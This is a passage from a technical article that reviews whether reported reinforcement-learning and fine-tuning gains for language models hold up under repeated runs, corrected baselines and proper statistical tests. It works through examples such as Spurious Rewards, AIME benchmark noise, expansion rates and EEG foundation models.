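The re-evaluation is more useful for refuting large claims than small ones. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. For Open-RS2 on AIME'24, the 95% interval for the gain, based on repeated runs, is −3.5 to +8.7 points. This excludes a gain of 10 points on those problems, but a gain of 3 or 4 is well within the interval.

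### Starting from a base model

Reinforcement learning (RL) did better when it started from base models than from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three RL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and the version its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
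|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 43.4 |
| Developers' instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 42.1 |

All three RL versions gained at least 12 points on MATH500 and at least 10 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, far more than random variation in the answers could produce. None gained more than 2 points on AIME'25.

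The evidence of overfitting is stronger here. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25. These changes differ by 4.8 standard errors if we count only answer noise, or about 2.4 if gains also vary between problems, as assumed above. Developers may have used AIME'24 to choose checkpoints, or its problems may have reached the training data. Alternatively, the 2025 problems may be too hard for this model to show much improvement.

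The scores don't fully support the study's conclusion that these RL gains are smaller than those from ordinary instruction tuning. Oat-Zero averages 1.3 points more than the instruction-tuned model because of a 12-point lead on AIME'24. Without AIME'24, it trails by about a point. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the RL-trained Open Reasoner Zero averages 43.0%, compared with 37.2% for the instruction-tuned version, although Open Reasoner Zero is 3.3 points behind on Minerva.

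Imitating a stronger model's worked solutions produced the most consistent gains. Five models trained this way scored between 18% and 41% on AIME'25, up from 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even the smallest of these gains is more than five standard errors of answer noise. (The study puts a sixth model, Eurus2 Prime, in the same group, but its developers used reinforcement learning.)

Imitation draws on solutions from a stronger model and the RL recipes don't, so this doesn't make imitation the better algorithm. Imitation can also be tuned too closely to particular benchmarks. OpenThinker2 beat the original OpenThinker by 15 points on AIME'25 but scored 6.7 points lower on MATH500 and 8.7 lower on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the developers' announcement omitted the benchmarks where scores fell, and suspect that the developers chose the training data to suit the benchmarks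 they reported.

### Baselines scored too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the researchers underestimated the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers from 2025 and compared each paper's baseline scores with figures from the Qwen developers or the standardised re-evaluation. They found that the baselines were often far too low, which left the benefit of RL unclear in most of the papers. In several cases, the model's reported score after RL was lower than the developers' or re-evaluation's figure for the same model before RL.

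They attribute the low scores to ordinary evaluation choices such as the answer format, the program that extracts the answer, the temperature, the token limit and whether the prompt includes worked examples. If RL mainly teaches a model to cope with a poor setup, a developer could get the same improvement by fixing the setup. Testing with more questions or seeds can't correct the bias that a poor setup introduces.

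The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. Even random rewards appeared to raise its MATH500 score by 21.4 points. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, critics put the untrained model's score at 64.3%, not the reported 49.4%. The last column below uses the higher baseline.

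| Reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Correct answer to a single training problem | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

About half of the gain from correct answers disappears, along with more than two thirds of the gain from random rewards. With 500 questions, a score near 64% has a standard error of 2.1 points. The 15-point error in the baseline is therefore about seven standard errors, but no significance test on the original scores would have detected it.

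The last column is only a rough estimate, because it compares a trained model in one setup with an untrained model in another. The better setup might also raise the trained model's score, in which case more of the gain would survive. To find out, both checkpoints would have to be run in the same setup, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their checkpoints and the models' individual answers. The differences between rewards, such as the 7.4-point lead of correct rewards over random ones, are more reliable because they don't depend on the baseline.

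### How the authors responded

The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the original results hold across several prompts. It also reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. This supports the critics' main point, because changing the prompt can produce most of the apparent gain from training.

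*Spurious Rewards* now interprets its own result more cautiously. The abstract, revised in February 2026, describes gains from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The 2026 conference version reports a strong effect in Qwen2.5-Math but none in the Llama and OLMo model families. It attributes the effect to GRPO, which can amplify a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information. One such habit is writing solutions in the style of Python code without running them.

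Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested random rewards separately. With GRPO and the older algorithm PPO, reasoning scores sometimes rose considerably and sometimes fell considerably. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a more basic algorithm, didn't. So a change after RL can be real and repeatable in one model even if the reward taught it nothing. Comparing the model with its version before RL can't reveal this, but a control run with random rewards would.

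*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. According to the revised abstract, 8.6 points of that gain went beyond format correction. The other 29 points, more than three quarters of the gain, came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

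That correction for format implies a baseline of 65.0%. The standardised re-evaluation scored the same model at only 51.7%, so even a careful independent evaluation may understate what a base model can do. An 8.6-point gain from training on one problem is still surprising, but it needs a much more modest explanation than a gain of 37.6 points.

### Five conclusions withdrawn

Kirouane and Petrocheilos audited their own project. For several weeks they had blamed the training data for the lack of progress on Greek benchmarks, and they built five more versions of the corpus to fix it. When changing only the seed moved the score by 7.7 points, they withdrew five conclusions they had already recorded about data selection, corpus quality and the training schedule.

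The most direct test was the data-selection experiment described earlier. A model trained on the best-structured quarter of the examples scored only half a point higher than one trained on a random quarter. The researchers scored structure by signs of real reasoning, such as trying an idea, noticing a flaw and correcting it. The selected examples averaged 0.84 on this measure, compared with 0.59 for the random ones. A model trained on all 62,562 examples did no better than the one trained on the selected quarter. Earlier results had suggested that smaller datasets worked better, but those datasets came from different versions of the corpus.

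Withdrawing the claimed benefits was right, but the study's heading, "Data selection does nothing", is also unsupported, because single runs this noisy can't rule out a benefit of several points. The seed experiment also removed the evidence for the other withdrawn conclusions, but it didn't show that they were false.

Repeating an experiment wouldn't have caught some of the project's other errors. In one comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models did worse than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models did better than the base model on the same questions, by 1.7 points. The loss came from how the models expressed their answers at length. This measurement error affected all 12 models, so their agreement wasn't good evidence of a real loss.

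Translation caused a similar problem. The researchers used the same commercial family of models to write the training solutions and to translate test questions into Greek. The base model scored 4.9 points lower on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, while the fine-tuned models scored slightly higher on the machine-translated questions. Fine-tuning appeared to beat the base model by 0.6 points when the machine translations were included, but the base model led by 1.1 points on the human translations alone.

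A later experiment was much better designed. Before using reinforcement learning to fix the model's formatting, the researchers wrote down their predictions, and they trained a control on random rewards. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, and the share of answers that leaked into the reasoning section fell from 3.5% to zero. Neither improved in the control. The model followed an instruction to reason in English 9.1 points more often, which was less than their target, and they reported it as a miss.

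### Gains in a model that never trained

Average accuracy doesn't show whether training taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points on AIME'24 when each model had one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points with ten attempts. For s1.1-7B, which imitates a stronger model, the lead grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. This suggests that DeepScaleR mostly became more consistent, while s1.1-7B learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

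The expansion rate is a more direct measure. Among problems that the starting model never solved in many attempts, it is the percentage that the trained model solved at least once. Xu and colleagues checked this measure by evaluating the same model twice with no training in between. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B left 25 AIME problems unsolved in the first evaluation. It solved 7 of them in the second, giving an expansion rate of 28% even though the model had not changed.

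This happens because zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't mean that a problem is impossible for the model. If the chance of success on each attempt is $q$, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^{128}$$

A problem that the model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 53% chance of looking unsolvable in the first evaluation. If it does, it still has a 47% chance of looking newly solved in the second, even if the model has not improved.

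The study contained 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which give 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across these pairs, the expansion rate averaged 17.6% and ranged from 0 to 36.4%. Training on the model's own solutions that matched the answer key gave 32.0%, and three runs of majority-vote training gave 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2%. All four rates fall within the range for the untrained model. Training on a stronger model's solutions gave 54.5% to 66.7%, well above that range.

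A natural fix is to require two successes instead of one. This brought the rate down to zero in the first frozen pair, but over all 110 pairs the rate was 5.8%, slightly above the 4.8% measured for one run of majority-vote training. A noise level estimated from a single control can be as misleading as a gain estimated from a single run. Xu and colleagues had to require five successes before the rate came close to zero.

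They therefore replaced the cutoff with a significance test for each problem. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model into 1,408 attempts per problem and tested whether the trained model's success rate was higher, correcting for the number of problems. When they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model, the test found no improvements.

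By this standard, training on the stronger model's solutions raised the success rate on 36 of 60 AIME problems in one run, while majority-vote training raised it on 19. Two more runs of majority-vote training improved only 4 problems each. Of the 22 problems that the base model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on the stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 per run, and the self-training methods improved 0 to 2.

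Ten of those 22 problems had no successes in the pooled attempts. Across all the runs, training on the stronger model's solutions improved results on five of them, and the self-training methods together improved results on two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). There is good evidence that a stronger teacher helps with rarely solved problems, but ten problems are too few to tell whether it gives the model entirely new abilities.

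Comparison with the frozen control also revealed real losses. On 1,163 mathematics problems near the limit of the model's ability, training on its own correct solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but turned 106 solved problems into unsolved ones. Majority-vote training turned 88 solved problems into unsolved ones. Re-evaluating the untrained model typically produced about 8 such losses. More than half of the losses under each method were also larger than any change in success rate seen without training.

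### Thirty comparisons outside language models

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, October 2026) shows how much the count of surviving gains can depend on the threshold. The study tested six models on five benchmarks. Researchers pretrain such models on large collections of EEG recordings, which track electrical activity in the brain, and then fine-tune them for tasks such as detecting disease. The gain here is the difference between fine-tuning the pretrained model and fine-tuning the same network from random starting weights, so it measures the value of pretraining rather than the change from before to after fine-tuning.

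Averaged over five seeds, 23 of the 30 differences were gains. Only five gains and one loss were larger than twice their standard deviation across seeds. Two of those five gains were for the researchers' own model.

Requiring a gain to be twice the standard deviation is a strict test. With five seeds, the standard error of the average is half the standard deviation as the study calculates it, so a gain has to be four standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. Ordinary 95% intervals exclude zero for seven gains and two losses. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, five of the 30 differences remain significant.

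The other 18 positive gains suggest that pretraining often helps a little, not that it usually fails, but five seeds are too few to confirm such small gains individually. If each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 23 out of 30 would be positive only about 0.3% of the time. The true probability is higher because the 30 results share models and datasets, so they aren't independent.

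Results from individual seeds were often misleading. One model appeared to lose 0.060 AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) on a test for abnormal slowing of brain activity, but averaged a gain of 0.059 over five seeds. The one clear loss, of 0.290, persisted when the researchers retrained both versions at three shared learning rates, though its size varied from 0.124 to 0.287.

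Weak baselines also mattered here. On a four-way test of imagined movement, the best fine-tuned model reached 35.1% accuracy, while a simple classifier that used only the strength of the signal in five frequency bands reached 48% to 49%. A real gain over random starting weights can still leave a model less accurate than a method that needs much less compute.

### Gains that held up

Some recent gains have survived repeated training. VEPO's average lead over GRPO, described earlier, was about two points on all three seeds at both model sizes. Fu and colleagues also chose VEPO's main setting on separate validation questions, which removes one source of selection bias. The lead varied by benchmark, though. In the main results for the smaller model, it was 5.9 points on AMC'23 but only 0.1 on AIME'25.

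*DAGent* (2026), which trains a model to plan and carry out research on the web, compared a new RL algorithm with GRPO on three benchmarks. The new algorithm scored higher with all three seeds on every benchmark, and the standard deviations were below 1.6 points. If the two algorithms were equally good, the new one would still score higher with all three seeds on a given benchmark one time in eight, so agreement between seeds is modest evidence by itself. The small spread is more useful, because with three runs of each algorithm, a lead of about 3.6 points would be significant under Welch's test even if both standard deviations were as high as 1.6.

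*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports an even clearer separation, but its p-value is 0.10. The paper trains models that revise a whole text in repeated passes and tests how well they repair faulty programs. The worst of three runs with the new method beat the best of three runs with the old one on every measure. As with the permutation test, 0.10 is the lowest possible p-value for three runs on each side, and the paper rightly warns against reading it as a null result. An audit that counted only p-values below 0.05 would record the gain as a failure.

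Other papers repeat only their most important experiment. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to meet written quality criteria without a separate grader, ran three seeds for its main medical result and found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Every other combination of model and subject had one run. This is a sensible use of limited computing power, but a small spread in one setting doesn't guarantee the same in the others.

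In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a different standard, paired 95% intervals. Their system has an AI agent write instructions for a teacher model, then trains a smaller student on the teacher's work. It beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning in all six combinations of benchmark and student size, by 1.4 to 9.0 points. The intervals exclude zero for four of the six gains, including all three for the larger student.

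Those intervals account for the choice of test tasks, but not for variation between training runs or for selection. The agent trained one student in each of five rounds and chose which to report after seeing their benchmark scores. If the five students were equally good, answer noise alone would inflate the best score by roughly 1 to 2 points. Subtracting that would bring the lower end of three of the four intervals to zero or below, so only the 9-point gain on Terminal-Bench would clearly remain.

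The students may really differ, so this correction could be too harsh. The larger student also beat ordinary fine-tuning in every round on all three benchmarks, which selection can't explain. However, the five rounds on each benchmark were all compared with the same baseline checkpoint, so one unlucky baseline run could have produced all five wins. Running the baseline a few more times would be the easiest way to rule that out.

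### Why there is no overall survival rate

Most published comparisons don't include enough information for a reader to check them. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce or study language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Three of the 198 model cards in the sample discussed earlier reported more than one training run. Neither figure measures how many of the untested gains are false.

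The audits didn't use random samples of published work, so they can't show how many reported gains survive re-testing overall. Chandak and colleagues picked papers that had drawn wide attention online, with 50,000 to more than 500,000 views. Surprising results attract attention and are more likely than average to be wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues could test only models with public weights, and they concentrated on mathematics, where several popular benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer. In the Greek and EEG studies, the researchers mainly examined their own experiments. None of these audits covers preference tuning.

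The standardised re-evaluation and the critique of low baselines aren't fully independent of each other either. Ameya Prabhu is an author of both, and the critique takes many of its corrected scores from the re-evaluation, so an error in those scores would affect both.

Adding up the counts would also mix incompatible units. One audit counts models, another papers, another conclusions and another individual mathematics problems. Even for a single set of results, the count depends on the definition of survival. In the EEG study, 23 of the 30 gains survive if a gain has to be positive, 7 if its 95% interval has to exclude zero, and 5 if it has to exceed twice its standard deviation.

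Low power makes the counts even harder to interpret. In the AIME'24 comparison, a typical gain had a standard error of about 2.4 points from answer noise alone, so a model that had truly gained 3 points would reach significance only about one time in five. If all nine RL models had improved by that much, about two would have passed the test. Three actually passed, before any correction for multiple comparisons, so the count can't distinguish a few large gains from many small ones.
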